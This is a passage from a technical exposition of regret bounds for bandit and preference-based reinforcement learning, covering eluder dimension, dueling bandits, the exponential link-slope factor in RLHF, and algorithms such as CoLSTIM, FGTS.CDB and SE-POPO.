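Suppose K such groups share no rounds. Then the squared differences between f and g over all earlier rounds add up to more than Kε². Both f and g belong to the confidence set, so each is within √β of the least-squares estimate, where distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. By the triangle inequality, f and g are within 2√β of each other, so their squared differences add up to at most 4β. Hence K < 4β/ε².

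Next, let τ be the number of wide inputs and write D for dim_E(F, ε). If τ ≤ D, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise let K be the whole number for which KD + 1 ≤ τ ≤ KD + D. Set out K empty bins and go through the wide inputs in order, putting each one into any bin whose contents it is ε-independent of. (An empty bin always qualifies, because two functions in the class differ by more than ε at every wide input.)

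Within a bin, each input is independent of those placed before it, so each bin holds at most D inputs and the K bins together hold at most KD. Since there are at least KD + 1 wide inputs, one of them fits into no bin. That input is ε-dependent on the contents of each of the K bins, which are K groups of earlier inputs with no round in common. By the first part of the proof, K < 4β/ε². Since τ ≤ (K + 1)D, the number of wide inputs is less than (4β/ε² + 1)D.

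If β is 19.8, as for the earlier class of 1,000 functions, and the eluder dimension is 10, the width can exceed 0.5 in at most about 3,200 rounds and 0.1 in at most about 79,000. The result doesn't restrict when those rounds occur. The width could stay small for a long time and then become large, for example because a new prompt brings up a kind of answer the learner has not tried.

The argument also works when updates are delayed. Osband and Van Roy show that if the learner refits only between episodes of H steps, the 1 in the bracket becomes H, because the learner can encounter the same unexpected result several times before it updates.

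### Adding up the widths

The count holds for every ε, which is enough to bound the sum. From here on, write dim_E for the eluder dimension at scale 1/T. Sort the T widths from largest to smallest. If the i-th largest width exceeds some ε ≥ 1/T, then at least i rounds had a width above ε, so

i < (4β/ε² + 1) · dim_E.

For i greater than dim_E, solving for ε gives ε < √(4β·dim_E/(i − dim_E)). The i-th largest width is therefore at most this square root, unless the width is below 1/T.

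Three contributions make up the total. Widths of 1/T or less add up to at most 1, since there are at most T of them. The dim_E largest widths are at most C each, which gives C·dim_E. For the rest, the sum of 1/√j for j from 1 to T is at most 2√T, so the square roots add up to at most 2√(β·dim_E) · 2√T. Altogether,

sum of widths ≤ 1 + C·dim_E + 4√(dim_E·β·T).

The regret of an optimistic algorithm is below this figure whenever the true function stays in the confidence set, which happens with probability at least 1 − 2δ (1 − δ for a finite class). The Bayesian regret of posterior sampling is at most this figure plus C. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) instead bounds accumulated squared widths, using a coefficient closely related to the eluder dimension.

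### Why the two complexities multiply

The regret bound depends on the covering number through β and on the eluder dimension through the number of bins. A class with eluder dimension D is a bit like D separate quantities that the learner has to measure. The confidence set allows a total squared error of about β, all of which can fall on a single quantity. Getting the width of one quantity down to ε can therefore take about β/ε² labels, and doing so for all D can take about Dβ/ε². After T rounds the typical width is about √(Dβ/T), and the widths over all T rounds add up to about √(DβT).

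This reasoning applies the full β to every quantity, which can make the bound looser than necessary. If there are A options whose rewards can be any numbers between 0 and 1, with no relation between them, the eluder dimension is A. The log covering number is of order A·log T at the scale the proof uses, so the general bound is of order A·√(T log T). But Russo and Van Roy also prove a bound of order √(AT log T) for posterior sampling in this case, by giving each option its own confidence interval. The general bound is worse by a factor of √A because its proof applies the combined error allowance for all A options to each option separately.

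The covering number and the eluder dimension are not fully independent either. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses a theorem by Hanneke that bounds the covering number in terms of the eluder dimension, but a small covering number does not guarantee a small eluder dimension.

### Easy to predict, slow to optimize

The standard counterexample is the earlier class of n functions, each of which gives reward 1 to a single input and 0 to the others. A common measure of complexity for 0/1 functions is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. Here it is 1, because no function gives 1 to two inputs. Prediction is correspondingly easy, since always predicting 0 on a randomly chosen input is wrong only 1/n of the time.

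Finding the input with reward 1 is much slower. Even without noise, a learner who tries the inputs one by one fails (n − 1)/2 times on average, or about 500 times for n = 1,000. Russo and Van Roy give the eluder dimension as n. Strictly speaking, it is n − 1, because the last value is known after n − 1 zeros. It is n if the class also includes the function that is 0 everywhere.

Russo and Van Roy explain the difference by what the learner is guaranteed to learn. The VC dimension treats the inputs as dependent because one possible observation, a reward of 1, would reveal the entire function. But an exploring learner mostly sees zeros, and each zero eliminates only one candidate. The eluder dimension treats an input as dependent on earlier ones only if their labels determine its value, whatever those labels turn out to be.

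Foster and Rakhlin use nearly the same class to show that no regret bound of order √(T·log N) can hold for every class of N functions. With a million options and 10,000 rounds, such a bound would be about 370, ignoring constants. But in 10,000 rounds a learner can try only 1% of the options, so it will probably miss the best one, and its regret must be on the order of 10,000.

A large eluder dimension doesn't always mean that a problem is hard. Li and colleagues consider threshold functions on the inputs 1 to n, each of which is 0 below some point and 1 from there on, together with the function that is 0 everywhere. This class has eluder dimension n, but input n is a best choice under every function in it, so a learner that always picks n has no regret. An optimistic learner may do far worse, as the eluder dimension suggests. At first, every input could have reward 1, so if the learner breaks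 ties by taking the lowest number, it tries 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches the threshold.

In a further example from Foster and Rakhlin, optimism does badly however it breaks ties. There are A ordinary options and log₂ A "cheating" options. Each cheating option has a reward of 0 or −1, and together these rewards encode the number of the best ordinary option in binary. A learner could try each cheating option a few times to identify the best option, then play that option from then on. An optimistic learner never tries the cheating options, because no function in the class gives them a high reward. Posterior sampling avoids them too, because they aren't the best choice under any function. With 1,024 ordinary options and 100,000 rounds, the regret is of order 10,000 for optimism and posterior sampling and of order 50 for the learner that uses the cheating options, ignoring constants.

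The same could happen with human feedback, where a person's judgment of a deliberately bad answer might be very informative. Foster and Rakhlin use an alternative to the eluder dimension called the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures the best trade-off between lost reward and information that any rule for choosing options can guarantee. The algorithm built on this coefficient does use the cheating options.

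The eluder dimension is also a worst case over the whole class, including functions very different from the true function. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) get tighter bounds in *Eluder dimension* by restricting the dimension to functions close to the true one.

### Linear rewards

For rewards that are linear in d features, the eluder dimension is of order d·log(1/ε). The proof tracks a matrix that records how much the learner has seen in each direction of feature space:

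V = λI + Σ φ_i φ_iᵀ, with λ = (ε/2S)²,

where φ_i is the feature vector of input i, I is the identity matrix and S is the greatest length of a weight vector.

Suppose the next input, with features φ, is ε-independent of the earlier ones. Then there are two weight vectors, with difference ρ, whose predictions differ by more than ε on this input, while their squared differences on the earlier inputs add up to at most ε². The length of ρ is at most 2S, so the λI term in V adds at most another ε², giving ρᵀVρ ≤ 2ε². Since ρᵀφ > ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives φᵀV⁻¹φ ≥ 1/2. Adding φφᵀ to V therefore multiplies its determinant by 1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ ≥ 3/2.

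So the determinant grows exponentially with the number of independent inputs. It can't do so for long. If no feature vector is longer than γ, then after k inputs the determinant is at most (λ + γ²k/d)^d, because a product of eigenvalues with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal. Comparing the two growth rates gives

(3/2)^(k/d) ≤ 1 + γ²k/(λd).

The left side is exponential in k/d and the right side is only linear, so k is at most of order d·log(1/ε). With γ = 1, Russo and Van Roy's explicit bound is

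dim_E ≤ 3d · (e/(e − 1)) · ln(3 + 3(2S/ε)²) + 1.

For the one-feature example with ε = 0.1, this comes to about 35, against a true value of 10.

Both dim_E and β are then of order d·log T. Taking the square root of their product times T gives regret of order d·√T·log T. This bound does not depend on the number of possible answers, so it holds even when there are infinitely many.

*Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, 2008) shows that no algorithm can do much better. In its setting, the options are all the points on the unit sphere in d dimensions (with d at least 2), and the rewards have standard normal noise. For every algorithm and every T ≥ d², some weight vector causes an expected regret of at least 0.006·d·√T. The general bound is therefore tight except for a factor of log T. The paper also gives an algorithm for the sphere that alternates between phases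 of exploring and phases of using what it has learned, and its regret is of order d·√T.

Part of that logarithm is unavoidable when the options change from round to round, as they do with a new prompt each round. For n options per round, *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) proves a lower bound of order √(d·T·log n·log(T/d)), provided that n is at most 2^(d/2) and T is large enough. At the largest n allowed, this is of order d·√(T·log(T/d)), which leaves a gap of about a √(log T) factor between the upper and lower bounds.

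### What the constants cost

The rates are nearly optimal, but the constants are large. For the class of 1,000 functions with β = 19.8, an eluder dimension of 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret bound is 11 + 4√(198·T).

| Rounds | Bound on total regret | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 (the formula gives 1,790) | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 5,640 | 0.56 |
| 100,000 | 17,800 | 0.18 |
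| 1,000,000 | 56,300 | 0.056 |
| 32,000,000 | 318,000 | 0.01 |

Until about round 3,200 the formula gives more than one unit of regret per round, which is more than the learner can lose.

Bringing the bound on average regret down to 0.10 takes about 317,000 rounds, 160 times the roughly 2,000 labels needed to bring this class's typical error on past inputs down to 0.10. A factor of 10 comes from the eluder dimension, which accounts for choosing inputs instead of predicting on familiar ones. The remaining factor of 16 comes from two steps in the proof that each double the error. The first allows for the two functions that define the width lying on opposite sides of the estimate, and the second averages over all rounds, including the early ones with large widths. The number of rounds depends on the square of the error, so the two doublings multiply it by 16.

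The eluder dimension can also be larger than the number of features. With ten features, weight and feature vectors of length at most 1, noise of scale 1/2 and δ = 0.05, the explicit bound on dim_E is about 775 at T = 1,000, and it grows with T. The resulting regret bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about four million rounds.

Actual algorithms learn far faster than the bound guarantees. In the 2014 simulation, Russo and Van Roy compared four algorithms over 5,000 trials, with 10 features and 100 actions. The weights came from a normal distribution with variance 10, each feature was uniform between −1/√10 and 1/√10, and the noise was standard normal. Picking actions at random would give a total regret of more than 4,000.

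| Algorithm | Average regret over 1,000 periods |
|---|---|
| Optimism with a confidence ellipsoid for linear rewards | 339.7 |
| Optimism with a confidence bound for Gaussian rewards | 198.7 |
| Posterior sampling | 97.5 |
| Optimism with a radius tuned by trial and error | 68.9 |

Russo and Van Roy chose favorable settings even for the two untuned optimistic algorithms. They set the allowed failure probability δ to 1 because smaller confidence sets worked better, although the theory guarantees nothing at that value. For the ellipsoid method, they also searched for the best regularization and supplied the true length of the weight vector, which a real learner would not know. The ellipsoid method's regret was still about three and a half times that of posterior sampling. They left out an optimistic algorithm based on Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis's confidence bound because it hardly improved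 over the 1,000 periods, even though its regret is within logarithmic factors of the best possible rate.

Tuning changed only the radius, so the untuned algorithm's problem was the size of its confidence sets, not optimism itself. In an optimistic algorithm, a loose constant in the proof affects the learner's behaviour as well as the theorem, because an inflated radius gives poor options a high U and the learner keeps trying them. Posterior sampling has no radius to inflate, so Osband and Van Roy expect it to be generally more efficient than optimism. In this simulation it also had the advantage that the weights were drawn from the prior it assumed.

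Russo and Van Roy found the best radius by minimizing average regret over the 1,000 periods. This requires a known number of periods and a simulator that supplies rewards for free. A developer who pays people for every label cannot do this cheaply.

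## What changes when the feedback is a comparison

The regret bound so far relies on labels that measure the reward of a single answer, but most human feedback compares two. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options each round and a person reports which is better. In a contextual dueling bandit, each round also has a new context, such as a prompt with its own possible answers.

### The pair as the input

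Most of the argument stays the same. The least-squares confidence set already covers comparisons, with the pair of answers as the input and the comparison function as the unknown f*. The count of wide inputs works for any kind of input. The covering number and the eluder dimension are now those of the class of comparison functions.

The rule for choosing inputs must change. An optimistic learner picks the input with the highest plausible value, but f* is highest when an excellent answer is compared with a terrible one, so the learner would incur regret from the terrible answer every time. Comparing the best answer with itself gives the least regret, but the label is random and carries no information. The learner therefore needs two good answers that it can't yet tell apart.

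To find such pairs, the learner keeps every answer to the current prompt that some function in the confidence set ranks best. From these answers, it selects the pair with the largest width for comparison.

Suppose the confidence set contains the true function. Then the learner keeps the truly best answer a*. Let a be any other kept answer. Some candidate function ranks a best, so it gives a* at most a 50% chance of beating a, while the true chance is at least 50%. The width at the pair (a*, a) is therefore at least

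P(a* beats a) − 1/2.

The chosen pair is at least as wide as the pair formed by either chosen answer and the best answer. Each chosen answer's shortfall in wins against the best answer is therefore at most the width of the chosen pair, so the earlier bound on the sum of the widths also bounds the total shortfall.

*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) describes Saha's MaxInP algorithm, a version of this rule for linear rewards. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2023) applies the same idea to policies. The learner drops a policy once another is clearly better, then runs the two remaining policies whose difference is most uncertain.

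### The cost of showing two answers

Each round now has two shortfalls, one for each answer shown. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) distinguishes two ways to combine them. Average regret takes the mean of the two shortfalls, and weak regret counts only the smaller one. If the best answer has reward 2 and the learner shows answers with rewards 1.5 and 1, the average regret is 0.75 and the weak regret is 0.5. Weak regret suits a product whose user sees both answers and keeps the better one.

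Weak regret never exceeds average regret, but Bengs and colleagues prove that, for some problem with d-dimensional feature vectors of length at most 1, any algorithm still has weak regret of order at least √(dT). Saha had already proved a lower bound of the same order for average regret. Li, Zhao and Gu later raised the lower bound for average regret to d√T, in a setting where the feature vectors of the available answers fill the unit ball.

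### Choosing an opponent

CoLSTIM, the algorithm that Bengs and colleagues propose, first chooses the answer with the highest estimated reward after a small random perturbation. It then chooses the answer that maximizes the estimated reward advantage over the first plus an allowance for uncertainty. The perturbation can be arbitrarily small, which makes the first choice essentially greedy, but the learner doesn't get stuck because the second choice explores.

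In simulations with 50 options and 10 features, CoLSTIM had lower regret than every other algorithm tested, while MaxInP did only slightly better than choosing pairs at random. CoLSTIM took about 7 seconds in total to choose its pairs, and MaxInP took more than 150.

Posterior sampling can choose which two answers to compare without adding an explicit uncertainty bonus. FGTS.CDB, from Li, Zhao and Gu, draws two reward functions independently from the posterior and compares the best answer under each. Early on, the two functions often disagree, so the answers differ. As the posterior narrows, both answers approach the best one.

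The algorithm modifies the ordinary posterior by giving extra weight to reward functions under which some answer would have beaten the past opponents by a wide margin. This "feel-good" term makes the learner more optimistic and gives a regret bound that holds whatever the true reward function is, whereas the earlier bound for posterior sampling held only on average over the prior. The proof requires the two reward functions to be drawn independently, so that the function used to choose one answer doesn't influence the choice of its opponent.

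Li, Zhao and Gu tested the algorithm over 2,500 rounds with 32 options and 5, 10 or 15 features. It had much lower regret than MaxInP and CoLSTIM, even though they used the best of four settings for each of those two algorithms. It also did well without the feel-good term, which suggests that the term matters more for the proof than for performance on problems like these.

| Algorithm | How it chooses the pair | Regret bound, up to logarithms |
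|---|---|---|
| MaxInP | Most uncertain pair among answers that might be best | d√T |
| CoLSTIM | Near-greedy answer and its toughest competitor | d√T |
| FGTS.CDB | Best answers under two posterior draws | d√T |
| Sta'D and SupCoLSTIM | Elimination in stages, with n answers per prompt | √(dT·log n) |

The last bound is smaller when the number of answers, n, is small. When n = 2^d, log n is of order d, so the two rates match. Bengs and colleagues left the staged algorithms out of their simulations because such methods tend to perform poorly in practice.

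### From an error in probability to an error in reward

All these bounds include a constant that depends on the slope of the link function, and that constant can be very large. When one answer almost always wins, a label gives little information about the size of the reward gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better answer wins 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.8% when it is 6.

Suppose that the true reward gap is z and the learner estimates z′. By the mean value theorem,

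σ(z) − σ(z′) = σ′(ξ)·(z − z′)

for some ξ between z and z′, where σ is the link function and σ′ is its slope. Dividing by the slope gives

|z − z′| ≤ κ·|σ(z) − σ(z′)|,

where κ is, as before, the largest value of 1/σ′ on the gaps in play. For the logistic link, the slope is 1/(e^z + 2 + e^(−z)), which is smallest at the largest gap. If gaps can be as large as S, then

κ = e^S + 2 + e^(−S).

| Largest reward gap S | Chance that the better answer wins | κ | Reward error allowed by a one-percentage-point error in probability |
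|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 220, more than any possible error |

For large S, κ is roughly the number of comparisons it takes to see one upset, where the worse answer wins. At a gap of 10, an upset happens about once in 22,000 comparisons. Only the frequency of upsets distinguishes a gap of 10 from a gap of 9, so a learner that sees none can't tell the two apart.

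This factor appears directly in the algorithms. CoLSTIM's allowance for uncertainty is proportional to one over the smallest slope near the true weights. In Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm, κ appears in both the confidence radius and the √T term of the regret bound. In *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, Mao, Fan and colleagues prove a √T bound for much more general reward classes, and it also has a factor that depends on the slope.

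The bound for FGTS.CDB has a smaller hidden factor. If rewards lie between −B and B, the expected regret is at most 10·e^B·d√T times a logarithmic term. The largest reward gap is S = 2B, so e^B is about √κ, or about 148 when S = 10.

Part of this cost disappears when the opponent is the best answer. The logistic function is concave for positive gaps, so if a* has a reward advantage of z over some answer, then

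z ≤ [S/(σ(S) − 1/2)] · [P(a* beats the answer) − 1/2].

The first factor is about 10 for S = 5 and 20 for S = 10, far below κ. The regret bound for the rule that compares the widest pair of kept answers is on these lost wins, so when S = 10 the rule's regret in reward is at most 20 times its regret in lost wins. But the bound also contains the eluder dimension of the comparison functions, which depends on the slope too.

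### The slope ratio in the eluder dimension

Bradley–Terry comparisons with linear rewards form a generalized linear class. For such classes, Russo and Van Roy's bound on the eluder dimension is of order r²d, compared with d for a linear class, up to logarithmic factors, where r is the ratio of the link function's largest slope to its smallest.

A small change to the proof for linear rewards shows where r² comes from. If two weight vectors give nearly the same probabilities for earlier pairs, their reward gaps on those pairs may still differ by as much as the difference in probability divided by the smallest slope. For their probabilities on a new pair to differ by more than ε, their reward gaps may need to differ by only ε divided by the largest slope. Each independent input is therefore guaranteed to multiply the determinant of the matrix V by at least 1 + 1/(2r²), compared with 3/2 in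 the linear case, so the sequence can be about r² times as long.

The logistic link has its largest slope, 1/4, at a gap of zero, so r = κ/4. For S = 5, r² is about 1,400, and for S = 10 it is about 30 million. The regret bound grows with the square root of the eluder dimension, so it gains a factor of r.

If the link is flat somewhere, r is infinite and the bound is useless. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* showing that the positive-slope requirement can't simply be dropped.

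The factor r² might still have been an artefact of the proof. Bakhtiari and colleagues show that exponential growth in S is real. They consider options whose features have length at most 1 and weights of length at most S, and measure the distance between a candidate and the true function by its expected excess log loss. For S ≥ 4, they construct logistic classes whose eluder dimension at scales up to 1/8 is at least

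((d − 1)/(4b))·exp(b/4300), where b is the smaller of d − 1 and S rounded down.

Any proof that relies on this dimension must therefore include a factor exponential in S, provided that d grows with S. But the constants are so small that the exponential is at most 1.002 at S = 10.

The number 4300 comes from simplifying a stronger theorem to cover every S ≥ 4. With enough features, the stronger theorem's exponent approaches S/40 for large S, but at S = 10 its exponential factor is only about 1.10, and the lower bound doesn't exceed d − 1 until S is about 290. For reward gaps of 5 or 10, the lower bound doesn't show whether the eluder dimension is close to r²d.

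### Restricting attention to nearly correct functions

The global eluder dimension compares inputs where the link is steep with inputs where it is flat. Bakhtiari and colleagues' localised version covers only small errors.

Here, an input is independent of earlier ones at scale ω if some candidate has total expected excess log loss of at most ω on the earlier inputs but more than ω on the new one. The global dimension is the length of the longest sequence of independent inputs at any scale ω ≥ ε. The localised dimension also puts an upper limit on ω.

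When the limit is 1/(4κ), the localised dimension of a logistic class is of order d·log(1 + S²/ε), with no factor of κ. At scales this small, it is enough to consider candidates whose linear scores are within 1 of the true scores at every input in the sequence. Changing a score by 1 changes the logistic slope by at most a factor of e, so the relevant ratio of slopes is a small constant, even where the link is nearly flat.

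The proof still has to deal with rounds in which the learner's chosen function is far from the truth. It counts them separately. Their number can be proportional to κ, but it grows only logarithmically with T. The resulting regret bound for the logistic model has two parts, up to logarithms:

d√(S·c*·T) + d²S²e^S,

where c* is the expected cost of the best option. The exponential factor no longer multiplies √T.

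These bounds cover losses between 0 and 1 that the learner observes for single options, but not comparisons. With single options, the learner can achieve lower regret when the best option's loss is close to zero. But in a comparison, two equally good options each win half the time, however good they are.

### Carrying the idea over to comparisons

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, extend the localised analysis to pairs. Their algorithm, SI-CDB, fits a reward function r₁ by maximum likelihood and makes its highest-scoring answer, a, the first of the pair. It then searches over all answers b and all functions r in the confidence set for the combination that maximizes

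2r(b) − r₁(b) − 2r(a).

Up to a constant, this equals b's estimated reward plus twice the amount by which b's advantage over a would exceed its estimate if r were the true reward function. The learner therefore looks for an opponent with a high estimated reward whose advantage over a might be much larger than estimated.

Let r₂ be the function found in this search. The best answer a* and the true function r* were also available, so

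2r*(a*) − r₁(a*) − 2r*(a) ≤ 2r₂(b) − r₁(b) − 2r₂(a).

Add r₁(a*) + r*(a) − r*(b) to both sides. The left side becomes 2r*(a*) − r*(a) − r*(b), the combined shortfall of the two answers. On the right, r₁(a*) is at most r₁(a), because a has the highest score under r₁. Write Δ for the reward of a minus the reward of b. Rearranging then gives

combined shortfall ≤ |Δ under r₁ − Δ under r*| + 2·|Δ under r₂ − Δ under r*|.

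Both errors concern the pair that the person judges. As in the optimistic argument for single answers, the bound no longer involves the unknown best answer.

Suppose both errors are at most u in some round. Then the combined shortfall is at most 3u. The true gap between the two answers is also at most 3u, because neither can be better than a*. The estimated gaps are at most 4u. With u = 1/4, every relevant gap is at most 1, so one over the slope is at most 5.1, even if other pairs have gaps of 10.

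This step works because the learner keeps both answers good. If only the first answer were near the best, the second could be terrible, and the link function would be nearly flat at the observed gap. So even a developer who cares only about the first answer has a reason to control the regret of both.

For linear rewards between −B and B, the bound on the total of these combined shortfalls is

d√(BT) + d²B²κ², up to constants and logarithms.

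Earlier work had removed κ from the leading term only for linear rewards. Zhang and colleagues report that the algorithm in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) has a leading term of d·B^(3/2)·√T. They improve the dependence on B and extend the argument to general reward classes.

The improvement applies to very long runs. With d = 10 and B = 5, κ is about 22,000 and the second term is about 1.2 trillion, ignoring constants and logarithms. The largest possible combined shortfall is 20 per round, so the bound is uninformative until about 60 billion rounds. With B = 1, κ is 9.5 and the second term is about 9,000.

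### The exp(R_max) factor in online RLHF

The same problem affects RLHF for language models, where the largest gap S is usually written as R_max, the range of possible rewards. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that all earlier bounds on the number of labels needed in this setting grew exponentially with R_max. Large ranges can arise on questions with a single correct solution. If a right answer beats a wrong one 999 times in 1,000, the gap is 6.9 and κ is about 1,000.

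They trace the factor to the same division by the slope, and argue that it comes from the way many systems choose their comparisons. These systems pair an answer from the current model with one from an older reference model. As the current model improves, it wins almost every time, and the labels no longer show which of its answers are best.

The number of labels a learner needs can depend heavily on which answer it compares the new one with. Suppose a new answer's reward is either 9 or 10 above the reference answer's, and the learner must find out which. If the truth is 10, each comparison with the reference adds on average only 0.000033 to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of 10, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 92,000 labels. If the learner already has another answer that is 9 above the reference, it can compare the new answer with that one instead. The new answer then has a 73%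 chance of winning if its reward is 10 above the reference and a 50% chance if it is 9 above, and reaching the same odds takes about 27 labels.

The algorithm from Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO, improves its opponent in stages:

1. Use the reference policy as the first opponent.
2. Hold the opponent fixed and train a policy for many rounds, with an exploration bonus for functions that predict more wins against this opponent.
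3. Make the trained policy the next opponent, and repeat for about R_max stages.

If the opponent is far below the best policy, the best policy beats it almost every time. Training brings the new policy's win rate against the opponent close to the best policy's, and a win rate well above one half means a reward advantage of at least some constant. The opponent therefore improves by at least that constant in each stage until it is close to the best policy.

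Win rates are then a good guide to reward. Let y* be the best answer, y the learner's answer and y′ the opponent's. Chen and colleagues prove that if y is at most 1 better than y′, then

r*(y*) − r*(y) ≤ 20·R_max·[P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

The factor is linear in R_max. The algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy using on the order of d·R_max⁷·log N/ε² labels, where N is the number of candidate reward functions.

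The seventh power is still large. A regret bound with κ in front of √T converts to about κ²/ε² labels. At R_max = 5, R_max⁷ is about 78,000, which is larger than κ² at about 23,000. At R_max = 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million, while κ² is about 485 million. Ignoring all other factors, the polynomial is smaller once R_max exceeds roughly 6.6.

The bound also assumes that the comparison function itself is linear in d features of the pair. With finitely many answers, one feature per pair is enough, but d is then the number of pairs. Linear rewards with a logistic link don't satisfy the assumption with the same d. Chen and colleagues extend the theorem to other classes through a general complexity measure, but such a measure could still include the exponential factor, as the global eluder dimension does.

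In experiments, the gain was small. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a simplified exploration bonus and a reward model in place of human judges. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO, which explores with a reward-based bonus, and 72.4% for a method without deliberate exploration.

A separate test varied only the opponent used in training. After three rounds, a model trained on pairs of its own answers beat the original model 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% for a model trained on comparisons with the original model's answers. These win rates, measured against a weak opponent, reflected little of the difference in average reward. Between the second and third rounds, average reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02 with the model's own answers, and from −4.09 to −2.63 with the original model as opponent.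 (Judging by the paper's text and main results, the printed table swaps the two third-round averages, which are corrected here.)

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also identifies the choice of comparisons as a problem. It proves lower bounds showing that the sampling used by earlier optimistic methods can explore inefficiently, and proposes an algorithm that targets uncertainty in the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. With a finite set of answers and no prompts, the algorithm's regret is polynomial in every parameter of the model. It grows with T as T^((b+1)/(b+2)), where b > 0 balances reward against drift from the reference policy. This is faster than √T for every b, and for b = 1 it is T^(2/3).

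### Which dependence on κ is unavoidable

A learner that compares its answers only with a much worse one needs exponentially many labels as the gap grows. If every gap it observes is close to S, the worse answer wins about once in e^S labels, and no estimator can recover the sizes of the gaps without seeing such wins. In the example with gaps of 9 and 10, a better algorithm would not reduce the 92,000 labels needed, because each label carries too little information about the gaps.

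When the learner may choose both answers, κ doesn't have to multiply √T. The lower bound of d√T contains no κ, and the leading term of Zhang and colleagues' bound matches it in d and T, up to logarithms. For single options with 0/1 outcomes, Bakhtiari and colleagues cite a lower bound of order d√(T·v), where v is the variance of the outcome at the best option. In the logistic model, v is also the slope of the logistic function at that option. A learner that compares two answers ends up with pairs of nearly equal quality, where the slope is close to its maximum of 1/4.

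It is less clear how much regret a learner must incur at the start. A learner that doesn't yet know which answers are good may begin with very unequal pairs. Their labels still show which answer is better, so SE-POPO can improve in stages without measuring large gaps. But a learner with linear rewards also uses the sizes of gaps to predict the rewards of answers it hasn't tried, and learning those sizes from unequal pairs takes many comparisons. The κ² in Zhang and colleagues' bound comes from this phase, and they give no lower bound to show that any such dependence is necessary.

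## Comparing whole trajectories when the dynamics are unknown

In a dueling bandit, the learner can show a person any two options. A learner that acts over several steps can only choose a policy, because the trajectory also depends on the dynamics, which give the probability of each next state after an action. When the dynamics are unknown, the learner has to estimate them while it learns the reward function.

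A second difficulty is that each label covers all H steps. If a person prefers one ten-step attempt by a robot to another, the label doesn't show which steps led to that preference. Standard reinforcement learning works backwards one step at a time, adding the reward of an action to the value of the state it leads to. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) points out that this calculation, the Bellman update, can't be used here, because the rewards of single steps are hidden and comparisons determine them only up to shifts.

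People may also judge a trajectory as a whole. A passenger might forgive one hard stop but not three. The best next action then depends on what has already happened, so the best policy may need the full history and not just the current state.

When a language model answers a single prompt, the dynamics are known because each new token is added to the end of the text, so only the labelling difficulty remains. The dynamics are unknown when the model talks with a user or calls outside tools, because the user's reply or the tool's output is uncertain.

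### From asymptotic guarantees to finite bounds

*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, credits dueling posterior sampling with the first solid regret guarantee for this problem. The algorithm assumes that a trajectory's reward is the sum of rewards for its state–action pairs, and chooses policies by sampling from a posterior. Its guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that the average regret goes to zero, but the theorem doesn't bound the regret after any particular number of episodes.

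In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano and colleagues give a finite bound. They describe each trajectory by d known features, which needn't be sums over steps, and apply the Bradley–Terry model to a weighted sum of them. With M states, A actions and unknown dynamics, their theorem bounds the regret by

κd√K + H²√(MAdK) + H^(3/2)·M√(AdK),

up to constants and logarithms. (The abstract gives a different expression.) The first term is the cost of learning the weights from comparisons. The other two are the cost of learning the dynamics by counting how often each action leads to each state. With 100 states, 10 actions, 10 features and 10 steps, those two terms add up to about 42,000√K. The first is about 1,500√K if the largest reward gap between trajectories is 5, and 220,000√K if it is 10. Either source of error can therefore dominate.

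If the dynamics are known, the bound contains neither M nor A. The horizon H then affects the bound only through the norm of the feature vectors, which may grow with H when the features are sums over steps.

Pacchiano and colleagues also show that lost reward is between 2 and about 7.4 times lost wins when features and weights have length at most 1. This seems to conflict with the earlier example of a safe policy and a gamble, where the two measures favour different policies. The results differ because Pacchiano and colleagues define one policy's chance of beating another as the link function applied to the gap in expected reward, not as the average chance of winning over the trajectories that the policies produce.

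Other researchers studied once-per-episode feedback, where the learner gets a single verdict on each trajectory, such as a thumbs up or down. The first results assumed that the verdict reflects a sum of per-step rewards, and later ones dropped this assumption. In *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues study a learner that observes the total reward of each trajectory. Their algorithm's regret is of order √(MAH³K) for large enough K, up to logarithms. This is also the best possible rate for a learner that sees the reward of every step, so with finitely many states and additive rewards, seeing only the total barely affects how regret grows when K is large.

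### Preference-based Optimistic Planning

Counting visits is hopeless when there are too many states to visit each one. In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen and colleagues avoid the problem with an algorithm called Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP). The learner starts with a class of candidate comparison functions for pairs of trajectories and a class of candidate dynamics. In each episode it does the following:

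1. It fits the comparison function to all past labels by least squares and forms the usual confidence set, with a pair of trajectories as the input. The width of the set at a pair is the preference bonus for that pair.
2. It fits the dynamics to all past transitions, forms a second confidence set, and computes a transition bonus for each state and action.
3. It discards every policy that some other policy clearly beats.
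4. Among the remaining policies, it chooses the pair whose comparison is most uncertain.
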